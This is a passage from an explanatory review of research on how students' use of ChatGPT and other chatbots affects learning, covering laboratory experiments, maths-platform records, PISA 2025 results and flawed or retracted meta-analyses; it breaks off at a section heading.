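Submitting ChatGPT's exact answer, rather than code with nothing in common with it, was associated with a score 18 points higher out of 100 on that exercise and two points lower on every later one. The later losses add up. A student whose similarity to ChatGPT's code was 0.1 higher on each of the first 20 exercises would have a total similarity 2 higher, and a predicted score four points lower on the next exercise.

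Students who were falling behind might both use ChatGPT more and earn lower marks later. Lehmann and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT's outages, which took the tool away from whoever was working at the time. When they counted only the differences in resemblance to ChatGPT's answers that outages could explain, the loss on later exercises grew from two points to six, with an interval of roughly two to ten. The immediate gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. Outages were not entirely random, since students who left an exercise open for longer met more of them, but the researchers adjusted for this. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because a six-point loss per copied exercise would mean that copying ten lowered the next mark by 60 points, in courses where the average mark was 95.

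The later marks were for homework, when students still had ChatGPT, not for an unaided test. The measure also detects only copied solutions, so it cannot show what happened to students who asked for explanations.

### Copy and paste

For that, the researchers ran two laboratory experiments at a German university in June 2024. Most of the students had never used Python. They took a 20-question test, spent 45 minutes on up to 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and then took a similar test without help. A randomly chosen half had access to ChatGPT during the exercises. All students earned one euro for each correct answer on the final test, and none could start it early.

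In the first experiment, the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers had not intended. They repeated the experiment three weeks later with copying allowed.

| | Copying blocked | Copying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 107 | 69 |
| Exercises solved, with ChatGPT / without | 16.3 / 15.1 | 18.0 / 14.3 |
| Gain between the tests, with ChatGPT / without | 5.4 / 4.8 | 5.0 / 4.2 |
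| Messages per student with ChatGPT | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Messages asking for a solution | 42% | 64% |
| Messages asking for an explanation | 31% | 18% |

Neither difference in test gains was statistically significant, so Lehmann and colleagues report no net effect on learning, but the experiments were too small to rule one out. In the second experiment, the adjusted estimate was about one extra correct answer, with an interval from roughly one fewer to three more. This estimate is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the immediate gain at Middlebury.

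Being able to copy and paste led students to ask for more solutions, but not for fewer explanations. Multiplying the shares by the number of messages gives about 1.4 requests for explanations per student in both experiments, while requests for solutions rose from 1.9 to 5.0. Students sent 42 percent of these requests for solutions before trying the exercise even once.

Among students with ChatGPT, those who could paste solved 1.7 more exercises after adjustment for their backgrounds. But they answered 1.4 fewer test questions than students who had got equally far without pasting. Each extra exercise went with 0.67 more correct test answers, so the faster progress and the weaker understanding almost cancelled out:

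0.67 × 1.73 − 1.41 ≈ −0.25

This is the main evidence that substitutive use lets students cover more topics while understanding each one less. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a student who reached the eighteenth exercise by pasting is probably weaker than one who got there by typing. Part of the 1.4-question gap may therefore come from differences between the students rather than from pasting. The ability to paste was also not randomly assigned, although both experiments drew on the same pool of students and their control groups did about equally well.

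The evidence that complementary use deepens understanding is weaker. Among students who had made equal progress, each request for an explanation was associated with 0.25 more correct answers and each request for a solution with 0.31 fewer. Without the adjustment for progress, asking for explanations made no difference to test scores. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that explanations took up time students could have spent on further topics. The better understanding might matter more at home, where there is no 45-minute limit.

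These students also chose what to ask, and their choices reflect differences between them. Six students in the first experiment had access to ChatGPT but never used it. On average, they answered 7.8 more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, a gain well above the average for either group.

Blocking copy and paste is easy, and the Taipei course did it too. It probably works by discouraging students from asking for solutions, since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who typed out the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it. It doesn't stop an AI agent from filling in the answers itself.

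### Students who knew least

Lehmann and colleagues also split the 176 students in the two experiments by their scores on the first test. In the upper half, students with access to ChatGPT answered about 2.6 more questions correctly on the final test than control students. In the lower half, the two groups' totals were almost the same, but students with access answered about one fewer question correctly than control students who had covered as much material.

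The researchers conclude that LLMs widen the gap between students and harm those with less prior knowledge. Their data support the wider gap better than the harm, because the weaker students' total scores did not fall. Even the stronger students were not experts, since the average score on the first test was just over three out of 20. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for the pattern after the main tests had found no effect. The wider gap does agree with results from the Nigerian programme, where students with better earlier marks gained more.

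Beginners may also be slow to notice the problem. Students with ChatGPT rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their actual gains would predict.

### Ten years of maths practice

Rismanchian and colleagues used far larger records in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. The data come from ALEKS, a maths platform that more than four million students use each year. The practice records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover 3.2 million attempts at problems, from Grade 5 to college algebra.

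ALEKS does not record whether a student has a chatbot open in another window, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem, such as one about mixtures or rates, into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move its parts on the screen, which was much harder to do with a chatbot. If students were using AI, the time they spent should have fallen mainly on word problems, whereas if they had just become faster or more careless, it should have fallen on both kinds.

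Before ChatGPT, the time college students spent on word problems had been rising slightly relative to graph problems. Afterwards it fell by about 2.8 percent a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 27 percent over eleven quarters (0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73).

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
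| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the average time older students spent on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. Rismanchian and colleagues believe that students who spend only seconds on a problem pull the average down. If so, many others may be working much as before.

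More than 400 American colleges and universities use the ALEKS placement test to decide where students start in maths. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. After ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell by 12 percent relative to graph problems among students at home, but did not change among those under supervision (interval −3 to +3 percent). A general improvement in students' speed would have appeared in both settings.

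Faster work is harmless if students learn as much. To test whether they did, the researchers looked at students who had taken the placement test, had a chance to practise on ALEKS and then taken the test again. They used only the one question in 30 that the program picks without regard to the student's earlier answers, which left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions.

Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. If 80 percent of answers were correct before, the odds were 4 to 1, and a 25 percent fall makes them 3 to 1, or 75 percent correct. The estimated loss from that starting level is therefore about five percentage points, with an interval from almost nothing to about 11. A fall from about 80 to about 60 percent, which FutureEd describes as a 25 percent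 reduction in the odds, would reduce them by more than 60 percent.

In unsupervised tests taken at home, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85 percent relative to graph problems. Someone who saw only these results would have concluded that students were getting much better at word problems.

### Other explanations for the maths results

Pandemic disruption or generally weaker preparation should have lowered scores on graph problems too, but those scores held steady. A change to the platform is also an unlikely cause, because ALEKS added no AI tutor or new hints in these years.

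A separate decline that affects only word problems is harder to rule out. If students had become worse at reading, or schools had set fewer word problems, supervised scores would have fallen even without AI. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no rival explanation predicts the whole pattern, including the faster work and higher scores at home. But the pattern could have more than one cause, with AI explaining the changes at home and weaker reading explaining some of the fall in supervised scores.

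The loss of learning is also much less certain than the fall in time. The interval around the estimated loss only just excludes zero. When the researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random, chance alone produced so large a difference 5.6 percent of the time in one version of the check and 2.7 percent in another. The practice records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so nobody has shown that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though a finding that students learn less from its exercises does not promote the product.

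The method may not work for much longer, because AI agents that operate a browser can now move the parts of a graph too. If students use AI for both kinds of problem, the gap between the two kinds will shrink even as AI use grows.

Strömberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in separate records from secondary students in China, whose homework marks rose while their exam marks fell. The students also finished their homework 30 percent faster, according to *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026). Their scores on entrance examinations fell by 18 to 24 percent, with the greatest losses after two years. The students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already finding school harder.

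### Short written answers

Written answers can show more signs of chatbot use than maths answers. In earlier work, Rismanchian and colleagues recruited undergraduates from three philosophy courses to take an online course on intellectual virtues, and told them only afterwards that the study was looking at AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* gives results for 70 of these students, while an earlier version of the study, *Artificial Integrity*, covers 81.

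The researchers looked for what they call "concerning" use, where the chatbot does most or all of the work. *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, an interim account of the same project, describes the signs they used. Some answers contained formatting code that appears when someone copies text from a chatbot, and others had content suggesting that the student had pasted the whole question into one. The researchers also checked for pasted text, looked at completion times, and read a sample of answers themselves.

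Between 41 and 70 percent of students had at least one such answer, depending on which signs the researchers accepted. In the interim analysis, the researchers had identified only 23 percent of students from the strictest signs, which were in content and formatting. Those signs miss anyone who retypes or tidies an answer, while looser signs may lead to some honest students being wrongly identified. Participants may also take less care over a study's quizzes than over work for their degree.

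### Answers, explanations and the instructor

Estimates of how students divide between substitutive and complementary use vary widely. In the two German experiments combined, students asked for solutions more than twice as often as for explanations. At Middlebury, far more students used ChatGPT only as a tutor than only as a ghostwriter. British undergraduates reported asking for explanations more often than for text.

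Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. A student who asks AI for one explanation and nine solutions would be recorded in a survey as using it for explanations, but a chat log would show that the student mostly used it to replace their own work. Incentives also matter. The Middlebury students could win prizes for what they learned and gained little by finishing early, whereas students usually earn homework credit for finished answers.

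Instructors may be able to influence how students use AI. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked 1,015 American college students how they seek help from AI, using Nelson-Le Gall's distinction between instrumental help, which supports the student's own work, and executive help, which replaces it. McQuiston reports that most students used AI for executive help, but those whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were significantly more likely to use it to learn.

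Students can use AI more for learning without asking it for fewer answers. In *How Generative AI is Reshaping Learning, Agency, and Equity in Higher Education* (Aguilar, 2026), encouragement was associated with less executive use, or asking for answers, only among students who placed high trust in AI. Other students may have kept asking for answers while also asking for more explanations, much as students in the German laboratory asked for solutions as well as explanations. Students who felt less capable in their course sought more executive help, as did those with Pell grants, the federal aid for students from poorer families.

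The researchers' findings are less consistent for students who avoid asking classmates for help. The report's abstract, reproduced in *How Students and Teachers Worldwide are Adapting to AI* (Price, 2025), links this habit to more executive use, but Aguilar's later results link it to more instrumental use. Both could be true if these students take more of their questions to a chatbot.

These findings are correlations between students' own answers at one point in time. Encouragement may lead students to ask for explanations, but students who already want to learn may also choose professors who discuss AI, or remember the advice better. Professors may also be more willing to encourage AI use in courses where an explanation is more useful than a finished answer. The survey did not test what students had learned. In the Nottingham trial, advice on learning with ChatGPT changed how students used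 it but did not raise their exam scores.

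## PISA 2025: chatbot use and the test scores of 15-year-olds

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is the largest survey to compare students' chatbot use with their test scores. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. Every few years, 15-year-olds in each participating country take a two-hour test on a computer and fill in a questionnaire. Schleicher (2026), who heads the programme, notes in *PISA 2025* that students do not revise for the test and that it does not affect their grades.

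The 2025 round of PISA was the first since ChatGPT's release. More than 760,000 students took part, from 91 countries and economies (places such as Macao that take part separately from the country they belong to). The test focused on science and also covered reading, maths and computational problem solving. Students had no chatbot during the test, so their scores measure learning rather than performance with a chatbot's help. The OECD published the first results on 8 September 2026.

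PISA points have no natural unit, so a difference in points is easier to interpret when compared with the spread of students' scores. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average science score in OECD countries was 482. A student who outscored 90 percent of others in the same country was 258 points ahead of one who outscored 10 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap is 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 100 points.

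### Four questions about chatbots

The questionnaire asked how often students used chatbots such as ChatGPT for four purposes: to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". The five answers ran from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14 percent of students in OECD countries never or almost never used a chatbot for any of the four, and about one in five used one almost daily.

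The share of students who never use chatbots for these purposes varies widely by country. It is 32 percent in Scotland, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, almost 40 percent in Japan and 4 percent in Viet Nam. In Viet Nam, 52 percent of students have AI draft their texts at least once a week.

These figures depend on students' honesty, and in other studies many students denied using AI when they clearly had. The fourth question is also vague. The OECD meant "to help me learn" to cover various uses, and a student who asks a chatbot for the answer to a homework problem and reads it through could reasonably count that as help with learning.

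### Scores by purpose and frequency

The table combines the Scottish Government's figures for average use in OECD countries with the pattern the OECD reports in science scores after adjusting for students' social background. "Moderate" use means between once a month and twice a week.

| Purpose | Students who do this at least weekly | Science scores |
|---|---|---|
| To help me learn | 45.5% | Weekly users match non-users; daily and occasional users score lower |
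| Preliminary research | 31.2% | Non-users highest; moderate users ahead of rare and daily users |
| Summarising a text | 29.7% | Non-users highest; moderate users ahead of rare and daily users |
| Drafting texts | 28.8% | Non-users highest; moderate users have less of a lead over the other users |

The widest published score gap is for using AI to draft texts. Students who never or almost never did this scored 509 in science, and those who did it almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*. The gap of 28 points is about 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group would outscore about 61 percent of the second.

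The OECD estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so the gap corresponds to:

28 / 20 = 1.4 years

This conversion is only a rough guide, because students learn at different rates in different countries. The OECD's estimates of the yearly gain in science range from about 14 points in the United States and Serbia to 28 in Scotland. At those rates, the same gap would equal two years of learning in the United States and one in Scotland. The OECD warns against using a single figure to convert every score difference into years of learning.

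The gaps for the different purposes cannot be added together. The OECD analysed each purpose separately, but a student who has AI draft essays every day probably has it summarise texts as well, so part of the gap for drafting may reflect the other uses.

### The adjustment for social background

The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that students from well-off families score 85 points higher than others across OECD countries. Adjusting for family background probably widened the score gap between chatbot users and non-users, because students who use no AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes and frequent users from better-off ones.

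An invented example illustrates this. Suppose that, compared with students who never use AI drafts, ten percentage points more of the daily users come from well-off families and ten points fewer from poor ones. Background alone would then put the daily users ahead by about:

0.10 × 85 = 8.5 points

If the daily users are 28 points behind after adjustment, they would be 19.5 points behind before it. The effect of the adjustment may differ because the OECD's finding about poorer homes is about students who use AI for none of the four purposes. Students who avoid only AI drafts are a larger group and may come from different homes.

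Family poverty is therefore unlikely to explain the daily users' lower scores. But socio-economic status accounts for only 12 percent of the variation in science scores within countries, so two students from similar homes can still differ greatly in ability, motivation and earlier schooling.

### Whether AI use caused the gap

The most obvious alternative explanation is that weaker students turn to AI more, a possibility Schleicher also raises. PISA tests each student only once, so the researchers cannot tell how the daily users compared with their classmates before chatbots existed. Even if AI had no effect, a modest initial difference would produce the 28-point gap, with the average daily user starting at about the 39th percentile of the students who never use AI drafts. The gap between girls and boys in reading is similar in size, with girls ahead by 30 points.

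Students who have a chatbot summarise a text once or twice a year score lower than those who never do, and also lower than moderate users. Two summaries a year cannot have measurably lowered anyone's science score, so other differences between these students and the rest must explain most of their lower scores. Similar differences may contribute to the gap for daily users.

Students who never use AI for summarising, drafting or research say they seek help more readily than students who infrequently use it for the same task. Weekly users generally report the strongest motivation to learn, whatever they use AI for. Their relatively good scores may reflect that motivation, so a daily user would not necessarily learn more by cutting down to twice a week. But daily users report the most curiosity, which counts against dismissing them all as uninterested in learning.

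The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that AI explains all of it. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* notes that PISA scores reflect everything students have learned up to the age of 15. Chatbots like ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when students took the test. At 20 points a year, students would normally have gained no more than 60 points in that time. For AI to explain the whole gap, daily users would have had to lose nearly half of that gain, even though many of them probably didn't start using AI every day as soon as chatbots became available. AI could explain part of the gap with a smaller loss.

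It is also unclear why using AI to draft writing assignments would lower science scores in particular. A student who has AI draft an essay misses practice in writing, which PISA does not test. Writing assignments can include science reports, and students who have AI write their essays may also have it do their science homework, but the questionnaire had no question about that.

The direction of the difference varies by country. Students who have AI draft their texts at least weekly score 36 points lower than non-users in New Zealand and 29 points lower in Canada. In Thailand and Macao, students who do this weekly or daily score 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates. Students in these places may use AI differently, or different kinds of students may have adopted it first. Either way, an average across countries is a poor estimate of how drafting with AI affects a particular student.

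Countries whose students use AI more tend to have lower science scores, but differences in AI use account for only 16 percent of the variation in scores between countries. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI relatively little and do very well. Singapore, whose government promotes AI tools in schools, also does very well. The OECD suggests that weaker school systems may have adopted AI faster to help catch up, in which case low scores would be leading to AI use rather than the reverse.

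Selection could also hide a benefit, since struggling students who learn something from a chatbot may still score below classmates who never needed the help. The drafting gap is consistent with the losses in the Chinese homework records and the American maths data, which are better evidence of harm because they allow comparisons of changes over time. PISA covers a far wider range of countries but does little to separate cause from selection. If a country linked its students' PISA answers to their school test results from before November 2022, researchers could compare daily users and non-users who had started at the same level.

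### What the headlines claimed

The OECD writes that its results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use on science performance". The Star's headline that users get worse scores is accurate as a description, but many readers will take it to mean that AI lowered the scores. Bloomberg, which wrote the article, explains in the text that the relationship is complex. It also says that weekly users of AI "to help me learn" outperform everyone else, including non-users, whereas the OECD describes the scores of these weekly users and non-users as similar.

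Fortune went further, with a page title shown in browsers that begins "AI is hurting student test scores", although the headline above the article is milder. In *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) first says the OECD found that AI "has led to" a drop in test scores, but a few paragraphs later quotes the OECD's warning against that conclusion.

The OECD was less careful when it introduced a video interview with Schleicher, stating that "higher performing students tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence". This reverses the finding, which is that students who do not use chatbots score higher on average. Only 14 percent of students avoid chatbots altogether and the average differences are modest, so most high-scoring students almost certainly use them.

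The boldest headline, from the Wall Street Journal, was "AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says", as listed in Byoviral's *U.S. Reading Scores Plummet on Global Exam* (2026), a page of news links. However, the gaps the OECD published between chatbot users and non-users are in science, and they do not explain a change in reading over time.

### Why the fall in reading cannot simply be put down to chatbots

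The average reading score for OECD countries fell sharply, from a high of 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, according to the Reuters report *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026). These averages vary by a few points depending on which countries they include. The OECD puts the fall at 28 points since 2015, 25 since 2018 and 14 since 2022, which means scores fell 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 from 2018 to 2022 and 14 from 2022 to 2025.

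| Period | Change in reading | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −3 | −1.0 |
| 2018 to 2022 | −11 | −2.8 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −14 | −4.7 |

Half of the fall since 2015 had therefore happened by the 2022 round, before students could use ChatGPT. But reading fell faster afterwards, so AI could still have contributed. Schleicher told K-12 Dive that the pandemic is not a compelling explanation either, because the decline "started much earlier". The early start means that neither the pandemic nor chatbots began the decline, but either could have made it worse.

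Younger children's reading scores are better evidence against AI as the main cause. PIRLS, another international survey, tests reading in primary school, mostly at age nine or ten. Schleicher reports that drops in PIRLS scores in 2016 and 2021 foreshadowed most of the later falls in PISA. Many of the teenagers with weak scores had apparently fallen behind in reading years before they could have used a chatbot.

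The countries where students use AI most for writing have not had the largest falls in reading scores. Schleicher lists ten countries and economies where more than 40 percent of students have AI draft their texts at least weekly. Nine of them have reading scores that can be compared between 2022 and 2025, and none of the nine fell by as much as the OECD average of 14 points. Scores rose by 20 points in the Philippines, 16 in Turkey, 15 in the United Arab Emirates, 13 in Thailand and 5 in Saudi Arabia. Several of these countries started from low scores and may have improved for other reasons, so the comparison does not show that AI helps. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots are causing the worldwide decline.

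Science scores also complicate that idea, because the same students, with access to the same chatbots, did about as well in science in 2025 as their predecessors had in 2022. AI could in principle harm reading without affecting science, since reading depends more on sustained attention to long texts. But then something other than harm from AI would have to explain the science gaps between users and non-users.

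One finding is consistent with AI having contributed to the decline. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from well-off families, who tend to use AI more, and by only 4 among disadvantaged students. The gap between the two groups was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025, so it must have been about 93 in 2022. It therefore widened before 2022 and narrowed in the years when chatbots came into use. But anything else that affected better-off teenagers more in those years would produce the same pattern, and the OECD does not attribute it to AI.

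The OECD attributes the fall in reading scores to many causes, and chatbots are not among them. Students struggled most with longer texts and more often gave quick, wrong answers. They also reported less effort on the test and less motivation to learn. 15-year-olds were already reading less for pleasure by 2018. Teachers spent more time keeping order, and more students were missing school. Tiredness does not seem to be the reason, because the fall since 2018 was usually even steeper among students who took the reading test first, according to the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*.

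Students reported spending slightly less time on digital devices in 2025 than in 2022, which does not match well with Reuters' headline blaming a "surge in screen time". The share who spend more than an hour a day on social media did rise, by almost six percentage points. DW, the German broadcaster, was more cautious and reported that the data cannot explain the decline. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) also warned that conclusions about causes can be tricky.

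### Lessons in judging AI's answers

PISA also asked students whether their lessons had included tasks in which they assessed the quality of AI-generated information. About six in ten said they had, and the share ranged from 31 to more than 80 percent across countries. Most of these students did such tasks only sometimes or often, and 22 percent did them very often. About eight in ten students had assessed information they found online.

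Among students who had practised judging AI's output, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less often or not at all. The Star reports that daily users scored 13 points higher if their lessons regularly included such tasks. By the OECD's rule, that is about two-thirds of a year of learning. The result seems to support the hope that schools can teach students to use AI well, and the OECD recommends more instruction of this kind.

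A footnote in the same chapter considerably weakens that support. The average association between assessing AI-generated content and science scores disappears once the OECD accounts for the social background of students and their schools. The association with assessing online information in general remains positive. The OECD suggests that judging AI's output may require both general critical skills and knowledge of how AI produces information. A simpler possibility is that the lessons are more common in schools whose students would score well anyway.

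It would not take much inequality to produce a difference of 13 points. With 85 points between well-off and poor students, the required shift is:

13 / 85 ≈ 0.15

If the share of students from well-off families were 15 percentage points higher among those who had these lessons, and the share from poor families 15 points lower, family background alone would account for the whole difference. The lessons may still help students spot a chatbot's mistakes, even if they don't improve results on a science test that contains no chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to assign the lessons at random and then test whether students catch errors in AI's answers.

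The effect of these lessons is unknown, but disadvantaged students are less likely to report having them. In most countries, head teachers of schools with better-off students say their schools are better prepared to teach with digital devices. Students from poorer homes are also more likely to avoid using AI for schoolwork, perhaps because some lack a good internet connection or cannot pay for better tools. The OECD fears that these differences will create a new social divide.

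The test scores do not yet show such a divide. The gap between rich and poor students narrowed between 2022 and 2025, because better-off students did worse while poorer ones gained little or nothing. Over the same period, the gap between the strongest and weakest students grew by about three points in reading and science and eight in maths. Weak students come from all kinds of families, so a school that offers help with AI only to poor students would miss many who are falling behind.

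## Meta-analyses and why many report large gains

Experiments on chatbots and learning have produced conflicting results, and PISA data cannot separate the effects of using chatbots from differences in which students use them, so teachers and policymakers often look to meta-analyses for an overall answer. In a meta-analysis, researchers search for every study that meets set criteria, convert each result to an effect size, and average the effect sizes. Larger studies usually count for more because chance affects their results less. Dozens of meta-analyses have reported that AI improves learning considerably, but many of these averages include studies that did not measure learning or did not make a fair comparison.

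### How one study can change the average

Suppose three trials tested a chatbot with 200, 100 and 100 students. In the first two, everyone took the final test without help, and the effects were −0.10 and +0.20. In the third, the chatbot group kept the chatbot during the test, and the effect was +0.80. If each trial counts in proportion to its size, the average is:

0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

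That looks like a modest gain in learning. Without the third trial, the average is:

2/3 × (−0.10) + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0

Many researchers also assume that the true effect differs from study to study. When results vary widely, the formula based on this assumption gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones. With equal weights, the average of the three trials would rise to 0.30.

Real data show the same problem. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of students learning to program. The average effect on exam results was 0.14 (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.47). In the three studies where the AI group could use AI in the exam, the average was 0.76. In the other seven it was −0.06, which chance could easily explain. The researchers examined six characteristics of the studies, including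 their length and the students' age, and only the use of AI in the exam helped explain why the results differed.

### A popular paper and its retraction

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT. They reported an average effect of 0.867 on "learning performance", and effects of about 0.46 on both higher-order thinking and students' perceptions of their learning. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.867 would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81 percent of the control group. That effect is nearly three times the average that reviews have found for human tutoring. Wang and Fan recommended using ChatGPT widely across grade levels.

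Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and it was especially popular on social media, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Early criticism got much less attention. Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) released *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, a re-analysis of the same data. Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, described many mistakes in copying data from the original studies. After two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan failed to resolve these problems, the critics urged the editors to consider a retraction.

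*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. In the *Retraction Note*, the editor refers to "discrepancies in the meta‑analysis", credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with first raising the concerns, and says Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. 404 Media's headline, *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, names the wrong journal. *Nature* is a separate journal from the same publisher.

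Other meta-analyses also report large gains, so the retraction does not settle whether ChatGPT helps students. In *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (2025), Deng and colleagues averaged the results of 62 studies and found an effect of 0.70 on academic performance. But 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 studies also appear in their review, so it is not an independent check.

### Tests with AI and unequal teaching

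In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies behind both averages. Some of the 20 studies that only Wang and Fan had included should have been excluded. One was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one had no control group, and one was another meta-analysis.

In Deng and colleagues' set, 48 comparisons tested students directly instead of asking for their opinions. In seven of these, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one such study, these students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. In Wang and Fan's set, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test in eight of 36 comparisons.

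Allowing AI in the test pushes an average up, and Maier and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how far. In their programming studies, the average effect was 0.82 higher when students had AI in the exam. If the same were true here and every comparison counted equally, these tests would have raised Deng and colleagues' average by:

7/48 × 0.82 ≈ 0.12

The same calculation gives about 0.18 for Wang and Fan. By this estimate, the averages would still be nearly 0.6 and 0.7 without the assisted tests, so most of the reported gain must come from something else.

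Differences in teaching probably account for some of the large gains. If one class gets feedback on its essays from ChatGPT and the other gets no feedback, the first class may do better simply because it got feedback. Lawson and colleagues found that the two groups received different kinds of teaching in 19 of Deng and colleagues' 63 comparisons, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. In another 33, the original researchers had described the lessons too briefly to tell. In six comparisons, the ChatGPT group also got extra practice at the kind of task on the test.

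One study that Lawson and colleagues cite made a fairer comparison. Students learned an image-processing technique by asking questions, which either ChatGPT or a trained teacher answered. But only six of the 63 comparisons Lawson and colleagues audited were clearly matched on teaching methods, practice and time. Students with ChatGPT did significantly better on unaided measures of learning in 27 comparisons, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the groups were matched in only one of these. They count the flaws but do not recalculate the average without the flawed comparisons.

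Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism a year earlier in *ChatGPT in Education*. They argue that a result is interpretable only if researchers describe exactly how students used ChatGPT, describe what the control group did, and use a valid test of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they checked from Deng and colleagues' set met all three conditions. Weidlich also co-wrote the later audit, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

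Weidlich and colleagues think the averages could understate the benefits of ChatGPT as well as overstate them. The averages are likely to be too low if students in the control group secretly use a chatbot, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies.

### Publication bias and small samples

Publication bias arises when positive results are more likely to be published than null or negative ones. A researcher who finds no effect may not bother to write up the study, or a journal may reject the paper. The average effect across published studies is then too high, even if each result is reported honestly.

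Publication bias exaggerates gains more when samples are small. In a study with 25 students in each group, the measured effect size has to be at least about 0.57 to be statistically significant. If only significant positive results are published, every published study of that size will report a gain of about 0.57 or more, even if the true effect is 0.1. With 500 students in each group, an effect of about 0.12 is enough, so the exaggeration can be much smaller. Without publication bias, small samples would make results less precise but would not raise or lower the average.

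Statisticians look for this bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Chance should scatter the small studies' results widely on both sides of the average. If the low results are missing, researchers can estimate what the average would have been with them. This estimate depends on assumptions about why results are missing, and the effects in small studies may really be larger, for example because of closer supervision.

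When Bartoš and colleagues corrected Wang and Fan's data in this way, the evidence for a benefit disappeared. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that their estimate fell to 0.37, so the re-analysis shows that these studies cannot establish a gain, not that the effect is zero. Bartoš and other colleagues later combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026). The corrected average was about a third of the uncorrected one, with an interval from 0 to 0.32. The data include AI tools older than ChatGPT, but studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results.

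| Meta-analysis | Studies covered | Reported average | Corrected average | Corrected for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 on ChatGPT | 0.87 | 0.37 | Publication bias |
| Bartoš and colleagues (2026) | Those in 67 meta-analyses of AI | About 0.6 | 0.20 | Publication bias |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 on maths | 0.52 | 0.50 | Publication bias |
| Maier and colleagues | 10 on programming | 0.14 | −0.06 | Exams taken with AI |

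Even a correct average would be of limited use to a teacher. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9, a range that includes both severe harm and very large benefit. The studies in these averages used AI in very different ways, from correcting grammar to tutoring, so we have little reason to expect the same effect from all of them.

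### Short studies

It is harder to say whether short studies raise or lower the average. Students may work harder for a few weeks because a tool is new, which would make the tool look better than it is. Short studies could also miss harm that builds up slowly, as seems to have happened in Strömberg and colleagues' Chinese records.

But a single session may also be too short for students to benefit. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.39 after one hour of teaching with AI, and a further 0.14 each time the hours double. This estimate comes from comparing different studies, and the longer ones may also have been better designed. Maier and colleagues found no clear relationship between a programming study's length and its result.

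### The newest meta-analysis and other replies to the critics

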